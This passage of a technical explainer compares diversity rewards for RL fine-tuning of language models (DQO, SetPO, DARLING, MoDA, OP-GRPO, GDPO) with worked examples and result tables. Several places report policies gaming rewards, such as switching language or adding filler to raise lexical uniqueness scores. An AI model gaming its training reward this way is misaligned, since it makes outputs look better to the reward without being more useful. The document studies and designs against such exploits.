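The program puts the similarities in a matrix S, with one row and one column per response. If every embedding vector has length 1, the determinant of S is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two responses with similarity s, the matrix has ones on its diagonal and s elsewhere, so the determinant is 1 − s². This gives 0.99 when s is 0.1, 0.64 when s is 0.6, and 0 for identical responses.

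An exact repeat flattens the shape, so one repeated answer in a group reduces the determinant to zero however varied the other responses are. This is a problem for training, because DQO uses the logarithm, which goes to minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix I, which changes the ones on the diagonal to twos. They then compare the full group with the group that remains when one response is removed:

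uniqueness of y_i = log [ det(S + I) / det(S without y_i + I) ]

For the four city responses, det(S + I) is 7.97. Removing one Paris response lowers it to 5.98, and removing the Lagos response lowers it to 4. Each Paris response therefore scores log(7.97 / 5.98) = 0.29, and the Lagos response scores log(7.97 / 4) = 0.69.

Chen and colleagues prove that this score lies between 0 and log(1 + K), but the upper limit is loose. With vectors of length 1, the ratio of determinants can't exceed 2, so the score can't exceed log 2, about 0.69. Lagos is almost at this maximum. A response scores lower the more copies it has. If the other answers are unrelated, a response that is one of c copies scores log(1 + 1/c), which is 0.41 for two copies, 0.29 for three and 0.10 for ten.

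*Forty Shades of Blue* describes DQO as giving every response in a group the same reward. That is true of the determinant itself, but the version with one response removed gives each response its own score.

SetPO (Set-Level Policy Optimization) also removes responses one at a time, but it has a different measure of the set. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind DARLING, describe it in *SetPO*. The calculation has three steps:

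1. For each response, average its similarity to the others. Call this m, the crowding around the response.
2. Average −log(1 + m) over the group to get the variety of the set, D.
3. Give each response D for the full group minus D for the group without it.

In the example, m is 0.7 for each Paris response and 0.1 for Lagos, and D is −0.42. Without one of the Paris responses, D would be −0.32, so each Paris response scores −0.10. Without Lagos, D would be −0.69, so Lagos scores 0.27. A response can get a negative score here because a repeat can make the set less varied.

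The logarithm changes fastest when m is near zero, so a small increase in crowding lowers a rare answer's score more than that of an already common one. The SetPO paper also proves that a response's score falls whenever its similarity to any other response rises and everything else stays the same. The higher similarity makes both responses more crowded, which lowers D for the full group. D for the group without the response doesn't depend on that similarity, so the score falls.

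### Where the measures disagree

The table gives the scores for the first group and two others. The second group has two Paris responses and two Lagos responses. The third adds one Dakar response, which I assume has a similarity of 0.6 to both other cities because Dakar shares a language with Paris and a coast with Lagos. GAPO's list still has four allowed cities, and DRA-GRPO's quality reward is 1 throughout. The last row uses average embedding distance, with no classifier.

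| Measure | 3 Paris, 1 Lagos: Paris | 3 Paris, 1 Lagos: Lagos | 2 Paris, 2 Lagos: each | 2 Paris, 2 Lagos, 1 Dakar: Paris or Lagos | 2 Paris, 2 Lagos, 1 Dakar: Dakar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| GAPO | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| MoDA | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| DQO | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| DRA-GRPO | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
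| SetPO | −0.10 | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

All the measures score Lagos above Paris in the first group, but by different amounts, which matters when the total reward also includes a quality reward. If uniqueness were the whole reward and GRPO divided by the standard deviation, every measure would give the same advantages, −0.58 for each Paris and +1.73 for Lagos. So would any other reward that gives three responses the same value and the fourth a higher one.

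In the second group, each measure gives all four responses the same score. DARLING's average score rises from 0.50 in the first group to 0.67 in the second, while MoDA's falls from 0.11 to 0 because every response now has a copy. But GRPO compares responses only within a group, so neither score leads it to favour one city over the other. The measures can balance the answers that the policy samples, but a third city has to appear by chance before any of them can reward it.

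In the third group, DARLING, GAPO, MoDA and DQO give Dakar the highest score, so training would make it more likely. DRA-GRPO, SetPO and average embedding distance give it the lowest score, so training would favour the repeated answers over the new one.

This happens because Dakar is moderately similar to all four other responses. Each Paris response has a larger average distance because, although it has one exact copy, it is far from both Lagos responses. For average embedding distance and DRA-GRPO, the order reverses once Dakar's similarity to the other cities passes 0.4. SetPO's proof doesn't guarantee that a new answer scores above a repeated one, because it only covers how one response's score changes as its own similarities change.

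In the DQO paper, Chen and colleagues make the same objection to average distance, warning that it can reward a few tight clusters that are far apart. In an extreme case, four responses form two pairs, with identical vectors within each pair and opposite vectors between pairs. Another four responses point in evenly spaced directions. Average embedding distance is 4/3 for both groups, even though the first contains only two different answers. The determinant with the identity matrix added is 5 for the first group and about 12.7 for the second, so DQO can distinguish them.

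The DQO paper also tested this by training models to recommend a city with a short reason, then taking 100 samples from each. The model trained only on quality kept recommending the same city. The version of DQO that used average pairwise distance produced mostly two cities, and the version that used the determinant produced the widest range. These results fit the argument well, but they come from one artificial task and don't show how often the problem occurs with ordinary prompts.

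My Dakar example also exaggerates the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.7 even between responses with plainly different ideas. If most different answers are about equally similar, the policy has no far-apart answers to settle on, and the measures will usually agree. DARLING also averages pairwise differences, but it avoids the problem by scoring each difference as either 0 or 1, so an answer earns no extra reward for being especially far from the others.

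### What counts as different

All these formulas require first deciding when two responses count as different. This is easy in the city example. With longer text, the program can compare words, embeddings, a classifier's judgements or chosen attributes, and two responses may count as different under one method but not another.

Word overlap is the cheapest to compute. For an ablation, Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a score based on 4-grams, which are sequences of four consecutive words or tokens:

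lexical uniqueness = 4-grams that appear in no other response / all 4-grams in the response

Consider these three responses:

- My first choice for a short trip is Paris
- My first choice for a short trip is Lagos
- You can't go wrong with Paris

The first two responses each contain six word-level 4-grams and share five of them, so each scores 1/6. The third shares none and scores 1. A classifier that compares the recommended cities would instead give the Lagos response 1 and each Paris response 0.5. A lexical reward would therefore teach the model to reword its Paris recommendation, while a semantic reward would teach it to suggest another city.

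Li and colleagues compared the two by training models with each one multiplied by the quality reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary user prompts and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. The maths scores are averages over four competition benchmarks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@128 also benefits from varied attempts.

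| Result | Quality only | Quality × 4-gram uniqueness | Quality × classifier uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers, NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 3.59 | 5.49 |
| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 48.7 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| Creative-writing win rate, ArenaHard 2.0 (%) | 61.1 | 71.9 | 68.8 |
| Maths, pass@1 (%) | 23.4 | 22.5 | 26.9 |
| Maths, pass@128 (%) | 53.4 | 54.5 | 61.0 |

On ordinary prompts, the choice of measure made little difference to quality. The 4-gram reward scored slightly lower than the classifier on AlpacaEval and slightly higher on creative writing, where the margins of error overlap. But compared with training on quality alone, it recovered less than half as much variety as the classifier did.

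However, the NoveltyBench comparison favours DARLING. NoveltyBench counts distinct answers with its own classifier, and Li and colleagues trained DARLING's classifier on the same human annotations, so the evaluation measures difference in much the same way as DARLING's reward. The classifier's lead also depends on the training algorithm, and shrinks to 3.35 against 2.79 with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation.

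The maths result is more independent, because a program checks whether each final answer is correct. Compared with quality-only training, the 4-gram reward lowered average pass@1 but raised pass@128 by about one point. The classifier improved both measures. Li and colleagues found that the policy often raised its 4-gram score by switching language or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

GAPO's results show that outputs can become much more varied in wording while barely changing in how much their meanings vary. Its training used only choices from lists, but Anschel and colleagues also sampled 100 outputs for each of eight writing prompts before and after training. They measured differences in meaning by embedding distance and differences in wording by a lexical score, 1 − Self-BLEU, which rises as outputs share fewer word sequences. For short poems, the lexical score rose from 0.73 to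 0.93, while embedding distance rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. For two-line dialogues, the lexical score rose by a similar amount, from 0.58 to 0.85, but embedding distance rose far more than it did for poems, from 0.21 to 0.57, a difference that a lexical measure alone would miss.

Embedding distance is better at recognising rewording, but it combines every kind of difference, including topic, style and argument, into one number. The shared prompt also affects that number. If two plainly different answers have a similarity of 0.7, MoDA's formula gives a distance of only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the useful signal then lies in a narrow range near 0, where differences in style could easily affect the score as much as differences in content.

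In mathematics, a reward based on embeddings may favor a change in writing style whether or not the method changes. The DRA-GRPO paper by Chen and colleagues presents two correct solutions to the same sequence problem as different reasoning paths with almost the same reward, 2.782 and 2.855. One reads like someone thinking aloud, with corrections along the way, while the other introduces formal notation and ends with a check of the work. The writing clearly differs, but both solutions could use the same mathematical method.

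The same paper reports that, for most prompts, differences in reward had little or no significant correlation with embedding distance. This supports scoring uniqueness separately, since quality scores apparently don't measure what embedding distance measures. The result doesn't establish that embeddings capture the differences a mathematician would care about.

A classifier can learn a more specific definition of difference from labelled examples. For ordinary prompts, DARLING's classifier learned from pairs labelled by people. It was based on an earlier classifier that could read only 512 tokens, so Li and colleagues trained a new one with a limit of 8,192. For maths, they sampled solutions from eight models, used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label whether pairs were equivalent, and trained a smaller model on those labels. The maths classifier therefore reproduces a language model's judgements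 about which solutions differ. The improved scores show that these judgements are useful for training, but not that people would agree with them.

People may want uniqueness labels to capture different things. After DARLING training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered the leather-wallet question with Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy responses as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons. A shopper who asked for one suggestion and no explanation would probably count only three distinct answers.

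Chosen attributes make the decision explicit. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, whose even-split scores for genre, style and tone appeared in the discussion of coverage, also reward stories for using different names. For each named person or place in a story, a program counts the number g of stories in the group that contain it:

name uniqueness = (1 − average of (g − 1) / (K − 1))^h

The average is over the names in the story, and h controls how sharply the score falls. Suppose one of eight stories has two named characters, Elara, who appears in all eight, and Tomas, who appears only in this one. The two fractions are 1 and 0, so the score is 0.5 when h is 1 and 0.25 when h is 2. A story with no names gets the average score of the stories that have some, so leaving names out gives no advantage.

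With this measure, a writer can see exactly why a story scored badly. But it would give the highest score to a story that copied another and changed the names, which is one reason to combine several attributes. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos use lexical and embedding measures only for evaluation, because models can exploit them in training. They report that rewarding the attributes also increased embedding distance, which suggests that the stories changed in more than the labelled features.

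Comparisons with human judgments are easier to find for judges that assign labels than for distances. The story judge came close to human agreement, but deciding whether a story is humorous is a different task from deciding whether two arguments make the same point. Fu and colleagues labelled 100 pairs of viewpoints while cleaning their data. Five language models' agreement with these human labels ranged from 64.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 93.0% for GPT-4.1, with Llama 3 8B at 78.4% and Qwen3-8B at 89.4%.

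The choice among the five models matters when building such a reward. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B are similar in size, yet one disagreed with the human labels on more than a third of the pairs and the other on about a tenth. A similarity model had already flagged every pair, so these were cases where embeddings alone couldn't settle whether the answers were duplicates. Such cases also decide a uniqueness score, because any of the measures can easily handle obvious copies and unrelated answers.

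## What does a format reward do?

A format reward raises the model's score when its response is laid out so that a program can split it into separate viewpoints. Free prose is hard to split because one sentence may contain two viewpoints and another viewpoint may take up three sentences. The main purpose of the format reward is to make the other rewards computable, since a program has to separate the viewpoints before it can match them to references or compare them with one another.

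A format reward is most needed when the goal is variety within a single response. When a reward compares separate samples, each sample is already a unit, and MoDA embeds the whole final answer. A format helps there only if the comparison depends on something the model has to state in its response. In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026), for example, a model writes Python code to solve optimisation problems and names the strategy it is using, and the diversity reward depends on how the named strategies are spread across the sample group.

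### How OP-GRPO scores format

OP-GRPO trains a model to answer in two tagged blocks. The first lists the viewpoints in the same template as the reference data, "In the perspective of [name], [explanation]". The second is a prose summary for the user. A program computes coverage and uniqueness from the list alone. Fu and colleagues warn that looser layouts, such as bullet points mixed with free text, make the similarity model less reliable.

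The format score has four parts:

- up to 0.1 for using the tags correctly
- up to 0.05 for the share of listed lines that fit the template
- up to 0.05 for the share of viewpoint names that reappear in the summary
- minus 0.2 if the list contains near-duplicate lines.

A negative total counts as zero, so the score runs from 0 to 0.2, a small part of the whole reward. The table shows scores for two invented responses to the question about lying to spare a friend's feelings, each listing five viewpoints. In the faulty response, one line doesn't use the template, so it has no name. The summary uses only two of the other four names, and two lines make nearly the same point about honesty.

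| Part | Clean response | Faulty response |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lines that fit the template | 5 of 5: 0.05 | 4 of 5: 0.04 |
| Names reused in the summary | 5 of 5: 0.05 | 2 of 4: 0.025 |
| Near-duplicate lines | 0 | −0.2 |
| Format score | 0.2 | 0 (−0.035 before the floor) |

Without the repeat, the faulty response would score 0.165, so its untidiness lowers the score by only 0.035. The repeat reduces the rest to zero, and would do the same to the clean response, because the penalty is as large as the other three parts combined. Once a list contains one near-duplicate, fixing the template or the names doesn't raise the format reward, and adding more repeats doesn't lower it.

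This penalty overlaps with the uniqueness reward. In a list of 20 viewpoints, one repeat lowers the uniqueness reward by 0.1. If the program also flags the pair as near-duplicate lines, the format score can fall by another 0.2, so it may discourage that repeat more than the uniqueness reward does. Fu and colleagues' training run without a uniqueness reward apparently kept the penalty. If so, the run doesn't show how much a model would repeat itself when neither discourages repetition.

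The tag reward overlaps with the coverage reward in a similar way. A program counts only the viewpoints it can extract from the list, so a response with a broken list also loses its coverage reward, which is much more than 0.1. Fu and colleagues report no systematic way for badly formatted responses to earn a high reward. Their ablations change the uniqueness weight, the similarity model and the matching rule, but do not remove the format reward, so its separate contribution is unknown. Anyone implementing the reward also has to decide what an empty list earns, because its uniqueness ratio is zero divided by zero.

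### Teaching the structure first

GRPO can reinforce only what the policy already produces. The OP-GRPO prompt asks for a structured, comprehensive analysis and the model's opinions, but doesn't mention tags or a template. If an untrained model used the right layout once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight samples would contain a usable response less than 1% of the time. In nearly every group, all eight responses would score zero, so all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the reward.

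Fu and colleagues therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning on the 16,000 example responses from Qwen3-14B, each presenting reference viewpoints as a list and a summary. They then use reinforcement learning on 12,000 examples. By the start of this second stage, the model should produce the layout often enough for the reward to compare the content of its lists.

The alternative is to ask for the layout in the prompt. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains models to give several answers to mazes, questions and tool-use tasks, prompts for a fixed number of numbered answer blocks. An instruction is simpler than a supervised stage if the model can follow it reliably. But Fu and colleagues want the model to offer several viewpoints when the user hasn't asked for them, so it has to learn to do this in training.

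The supervised examples teach the model both the layout and how to answer with a range of viewpoints. The main results compare the fully trained models with prompted ones, so they combine the effects of both training stages. The matching ablation gives some indirect evidence about what the examples contribute. The version with the off-the-shelf similarity model and naive matching presumably went through the same supervised stage, yet it did only about as well as the original model prompted for several perspectives. The examples alone therefore probably don't explain the gains, unless the poor reward undid some of what the model had learned from them.

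### From the list to the summary

Because the response is split into two blocks, the coverage reward scores only the list, while people read the summary. A summary that explains every viewpoint in the list therefore earns the same coverage reward as one that explains half of them. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response, so a poor summary that follows a good list becomes more likely along with the list.

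Fu and colleagues tested whether the summaries improved anyway. At different checkpoints in training, they used the NLI model to measure how well each summary block implied the reference viewpoints. The score kept rising during training while the length of the summaries stayed stable, so length doesn't explain the increase. The gains in the list seem to carry over to the summaries.

This is probably because the model writes the summary after the list, with the list in its context. The supervised examples taught it to restate the listed viewpoints in prose, so a better list gives it better material. The name-reuse reward may also help, since it is the only part of the total reward that depends directly on the summary's content.

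That incentive is weak, however. In the printed response about stealing from a corrupt government, the summary omits "Equality", one of the 13 listed viewpoints, which is that redistributing the money could reduce economic inequality. With 13 names, omitting one lowers the reward by 0.05 / 13, or about 0.004. The summary also combines the duty to protect the public interest with the duty to promote justice in one sentence, so readers can't tell that they were separate entries. In another printed response, about playing video games when there is no work to do, the summary includes all ten names.

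A summary can also reuse a viewpoint's name without keeping its argument. For example, it could mention "honesty, kindness and trust" in a single clause and earn the full 0.05 without giving any reasons. The rising NLI scores suggest that this isn't what usually happens, but they compare summaries with the reference viewpoints, not with the viewpoints that the response itself lists. To measure how many of its listed viewpoints a response preserves in its summary, an evaluator could check each one against the summary with the same NLI model.

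The cause of the transfer is also unclear, because Fu and colleagues did not train a version without the name-reuse reward or one with a reward computed from the summary itself. Rewarding the summary directly might work better, but it would mean scoring free prose, which the list was meant to avoid. The checkpoint test doesn't show whether people who hold the viewpoints would recognise them in the summary, where each may get only part of a sentence.

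The division also affects comparisons of length. The summaries from three OP-GRPO models averaged between 314 and 349 tokens, not counting the list, while GPT-OSS, a larger model prompted for several perspectives, averaged 897. In the video-game example, the list and the summary each have a little under 300 words, so the model generates about twice as much text as the user reads.

### Partial credit, zeros and penalties

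In other systems, the format reward checks different things. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* averages two checks, one on the code block and one on how the response declares its strategy, so a response that passes only one gets half the credit. A separate check compares the declared strategy with the response's content. If they don't match, the response gets no diversity reward and doesn't enter the strategy counts, so that a false label can't change other responses' scores.

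*Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) requires a response to propose one to five candidate solutions, select exactly one, and work through it. Because a single candidate is enough to pass, the format only allows variety, and a separate diversity reward encourages it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses the format reward to enforce uniqueness. Its main reward counts how many of a response's answers are in the set of correct ones, so a model could otherwise learn to repeat the same correct answer.

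*Vector Policy Optimization* has a stricter rule for unreadable output. A missing or unparsable answer block gets zero on every score but doesn't invalidate the other blocks. If a response has no readable block, its total reward is zero. The program also ignores any blocks beyond the number requested, so a model can't raise its reward by adding more answers.

During training, the program keeps the first copy of a repeated answer and replaces later copies with zeros. This rule is milder than OP-GRPO's because it removes only the credit for the copy. For mazes, a duplicate is an identical sequence of moves. For the other tasks, answers with identical scores count as duplicates, even if the answers themselves differ. The rule doesn't affect the method's own reward, which takes the best score across the answers, but it does affect the comparison method, which adds the scores up.

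Scoring unreadable output 0 works well once the model gets some answers right, but it provides no guidance when every answer is wrong. Suppose a group contains two readable but wrong responses and two unreadable ones. Under this rule, all four score 0 and have zero advantage. With a format reward of 0.2, the readable responses get advantages of +1 and the unreadable ones −1, so the model can learn the format before it learns the task. When all four are readable, the format reward no longer separates them.

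In GRPO, a format reward has the same effect as a format penalty of the same size. Giving readable responses 0.2 and unreadable ones 0 produces the same advantages as giving them 0 and −0.2, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. MoDA's penalties differ from OP-GRPO's format reward in purpose.

*Forty Shades of Blue* describes three penalties in MoDA: for excessive length, for answering in the wrong language, and for formatting problems or leaked role labels. The penalties discourage faults that can raise the diversity score without making the answers more useful. If one answer repeated the role number from its prompt ("As role 3") and another switched to Chinese, their embeddings could be farther apart even if both recommended Paris. The score can be computed without these penalties, since a program can embed any text.

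A penalty works only if it is larger than the reward a response can gain from the fault. MoDA multiplies its diversity score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 100, while the language penalty usually has a weight of 0.1. If a complete mismatch counts as 1, a rise of just 0.001 in the diversity score would cancel the penalty, provided the response passed MoDA's quality gate. This may be why the penalty needed a higher weight for GLM-4-9B, which often answered in the wrong language.

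The higher weight is 100 in the paper's text but 10 in its table of settings. On the same assumption, a weight of 100 would cancel the largest possible diversity reward, but with a weight of 10, a language switch would still increase the total reward if it raised the score by more than 0.1. The penalty for formatting and leaked labels is harder to reproduce, because it has no listed weight and the detailed pseudocode omits it.

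If a program can recognise a label, removing it before scoring is safer than penalising it. In one of MoDA's ablations, each role had to start its response with a different word, such as "APPLE" or "BANANA". The program deleted these words before computing the quality and diversity scores, so they couldn't affect either one.

Unwanted text is harder to remove or penalise when it has no fixed form. MoDA's length penalty starts at 512 tokens for every prompt, and its quality reward model tends to give long responses higher scores. After training, GLM-4-9B often opened with preambles such as "As a model...". When a question needs only a short answer, a response with such a preamble can easily stay under 512 tokens. Deleting the preambles raised GLM-4-9B's quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30.

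## How are the components combined and weighted?

GRPO needs one number per response, so a program has to combine the scores for coverage, uniqueness, format and quality. It can add or multiply them. It can also use a quality gate, which rewards variety only when a response is good enough.

The table applies each rule to three responses with invented scores between 0 and 1. The gated sum adds uniqueness only when quality is at least 0.5.

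| Response | Quality | Uniqueness | Sum | Product | Gated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but common | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| Good and less common | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 1.3 |
| Poor but unique | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

All three rules rank the good, less common response first. The sum and the product rank the poor response above the polished one because its uniqueness makes up for its low quality, and only the gate ranks the poor response last.

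The ranking by sum also depends on the weights. If uniqueness counted half as much, the first two responses would tie at 1.0 and the poor one would drop to last place with 0.7. The same change would halve every product and leave their order unchanged.

### Adding the scores

OP-GRPO uses a sum. Fu and colleagues write the total reward as

R = α_cov × coverage + α_uniq × uniqueness + format

During training they replace the first two terms with stepped scales. The uniqueness steps run from 0 to 0.3 and the format reward from 0 to 0.2, as described earlier. Coverage has the largest scale:

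| Share of references covered | Coverage reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| Above 0 and below 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 or more | 1.5 |

A perfect response receives a total reward of 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.0. Standard GRPO removes the overall scale of the reward, so only the ratios between the three components matter.

Because of the steps, the value of a matching viewpoint depends on the number of references. With five references, the first match adds 0.6 to the coverage reward, the next three add 0.3 each, and the fifth adds nothing, because covering 80% of the references reaches the top step. With ten references, only the first, second, fourth, sixth and eighth matches raise the reward. Once a response has covered 80% of the references, another viewpoint can't raise its coverage reward, but it can lower the uniqueness reward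 if it repeats an earlier one.

Two hypothetical responses to the question about lying to spare a friend's feelings show how the three terms interact. In this example, the question has five references. Response A lists six viewpoints in a clean format, and Response B lists twelve but repeats itself.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| References matched | 3 of 5: 1.2 | 4 of 5: 1.5 |
| Distinct viewpoints | 5 of 6: 0.2 | 7 of 12: 0 |
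| Format | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.5 |

A scores higher even though it covers less. Without the uniqueness term, B would score 1.5 to A's 1.4, and training would favour B's padded list.

A's lead is small and depends on the assumption that two of its viewpoints, which are similar enough to merge into one cluster, don't also count as near-duplicate lines. If they did, A would lose its format reward and its total would be 1.4, lower than B's.

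The stepped scales also affect the result. With the linear formula and weights of 1.5 and 0.3, A would earn 0.9 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.35 and B would earn 1.2 + 0.175 = 1.375, so implementing the equation without the steps would reverse the result.

Fu and colleagues tested four ratios of coverage to uniqueness by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each. The table gives the average NLI score, which measures how well responses imply the reference viewpoints, and a uniqueness score, both as percentages.

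| Coverage : uniqueness | NLI, 5 viewpoints | NLI, 10 viewpoints | Uniqueness, 5 viewpoints | Uniqueness, 10 viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 53.9 | 42.1 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| 5:1 | 54.6 | 42.3 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| 3:1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| 1:1 | 43.7 | 32.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

Adding the uniqueness component at 5:1 removed most of the repetition and barely changed coverage. Raising its weight further, from 5:1 to 1:1, added just over one point of uniqueness and lowered coverage by more than ten points.

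The penalty for repeating a viewpoint may explain that loss. Suppose a response has five distinct viewpoints, the coverage scale stays the same, and the uniqueness steps grow in proportion to their weight. A sixth viewpoint usually earns 0.3 if it matches a new reference. If it repeats an earlier viewpoint, the uniqueness ratio falls to 5/6 and the response loses a third of its uniqueness reward. This penalty is 0.1 at 5:1, 0.17 at 3:1 and 0.5 at 1:1.

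Before any format penalty, adding a sixth viewpoint raises the expected reward under a 5:1 weighting of coverage to uniqueness if a new match is at least a third as likely as a repeat. At 1:1, a new match has to be about 1.7 times as likely as a repeat. A heavier uniqueness weight therefore favours short lists, which can't cover many references.

The ablation supports a small uniqueness weight, but it doesn't show that 5:1 is the best ratio. It includes only one model and no ratios between 5:1 and 1:0, where coverage might be just as good. Fu and colleagues then used 5:1 for every other model without tuning it again.

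### Nominal and effective weights

A ratio of 5:1 compares the most that each component can pay. How much a component affects training depends on how much it varies within a sample group. If c, u and f are the coverage, uniqueness and format rewards after scaling, a response's advantage is

A_i = [(c_i − mean c) + (u_i − mean u) + (f_i − mean f)] / standard deviation of the totals

A component that gives every response in the group the same reward adds nothing to the normalized advantages, whatever its nominal weight. Otherwise, the typical size of its contribution is the standard deviation of its weighted rewards divided by the standard deviation of the total rewards. This ratio is the component's effective weight, and it changes from one group to the next.

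A difference of 0.1 in uniqueness can produce the same training signal as a difference of 0.9 in coverage. For example, if four responses in a group receive coverage rewards of 1.5, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and the other components are equal, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If every response in a second group of four receives 0.9 for coverage and 0.2 for format, but the uniqueness rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1.

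When responses tie on coverage, the small terms determine their ranking. If they also tie on uniqueness, format determines it. Leaving one of 13 viewpoint names out of the summary lowers the format reward by only 0.004, but if one response in a group of four omitted a name and everything else tied, its advantage would be −1.73.

Stepped scales make ties more common because responses with different coverage can get the same score. Ties should also become more common as training succeeds and more responses get the top score. The effective weights can then shift towards uniqueness and format even if the settings don't change.

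One fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages would then be ±0.45 in the first example and ±0.05 in the second, which preserves the difference in size. DARLING (Li et al.) does this to avoid amplifying noise. It treats each reward as a true value plus a random error. If the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the variation in their rewards is error, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that error as large as a real difference between responses to another prompt.

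Their results support this for ordinary prompts. Omitting the division raised DARLING's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 51.6% to 55.2%, along with the gain in distinct answers mentioned earlier. It also raised the win rate of a model trained on quality alone, from 48.7% to 52.6%. In mathematics, where a program marks each answer right or wrong without noise, omitting the division made little difference.

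In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for a different task. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The model used the correct format 4.7% of the time before training, 76.3% after training with standard GRPO, and 0% after training without the division.

These findings are compatible, because amplifying a small reward helps when the reward is reliable and does harm when it is mostly noise. When the responses in a group tie on correctness, dividing by the standard deviation scales a difference in format up to a full-strength training signal. Without the division, that difference stays small compared with differences in correctness, which probably explains why the model failed to learn the format. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to unstable training.

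### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' own solution is to change the order of the steps. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), does the following:

1. Within each sample group, subtract the mean of each reward and divide by that reward's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
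3. Normalise these sums across the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow as more rewards are added.

They illustrate the difference with two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. Suppose that the first response earns neither reward. If the second earns one of them, the totals are 0 and 1. If it earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, because it divides away the larger gap. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses.)

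With GDPO, the totals 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71, because only one reward differs. The totals 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41, because both rewards differ and their normalised values add up. The final step divides all the advantages in the batch by the same number, so a response that meets both goals keeps its larger advantage.

This also brings the relative effect of the rewards closer to the ratio of their weights. In the two groups of four above, GDPO with weights of 5 and 1 would give, before the final step, advantages of ±5 for the difference in coverage in one group and ±1 for the difference in uniqueness in the other.

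GDPO doesn't resolve every tie, however. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that all total 1, where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. They expect GDPO to give nonzero advantages. The normalised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to 1 for every response, because their normalised values are then equal and opposite.

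In the experiments, GDPO's gains were moderate but fairly consistent. The tool-calling results are averages over five runs:

| Model | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 91.5% of its responses were too long. GRPO reduced the share of overlong responses to 10.8% but lowered the score to 23.1%, while GDPO reduced the share to 6.5% and left the score almost unchanged at 29.4%. In programming tasks with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's code had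 fewer bugs and its responses broke the length limit less often.

None of these tasks included a reward for variety. Coverage and uniqueness scores are noisier than format or length checks, and GDPO has a weakness with rewards that hardly vary because it divides each reward by its own standard deviation. Li and colleagues' objection therefore applies to every component separately.

For example, half of a set of eight responses might have a coverage reward of 0.9 and half 1.5. All get the full format reward except one, which loses 0.004 for leaving out one of 13 names. In GRPO, the omission lowers that response's advantage by about 0.01. In GDPO, the normalised format score is −2.65 for that response and +0.38 for the others. With a format weight of 0.2, the omission lowers the response's weighted score by 0.6 before the final step. With a coverage weight of 1.5, the difference between the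 two coverage levels is 3. The penalty for a missing name is therefore a fifth of the difference made by two steps of coverage, compared with about 1/150 in the original sum.

A program could limit this by setting a floor on the standard deviation. If it always divided by at least 0.05, the penalty for the omission would be about 0.015. But the floor is another setting to choose, and it must be large enough to suppress noise without suppressing small differences that matter.

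### Multiplying the scores

DARLING avoids weights by using a product:

reward = quality × uniqueness

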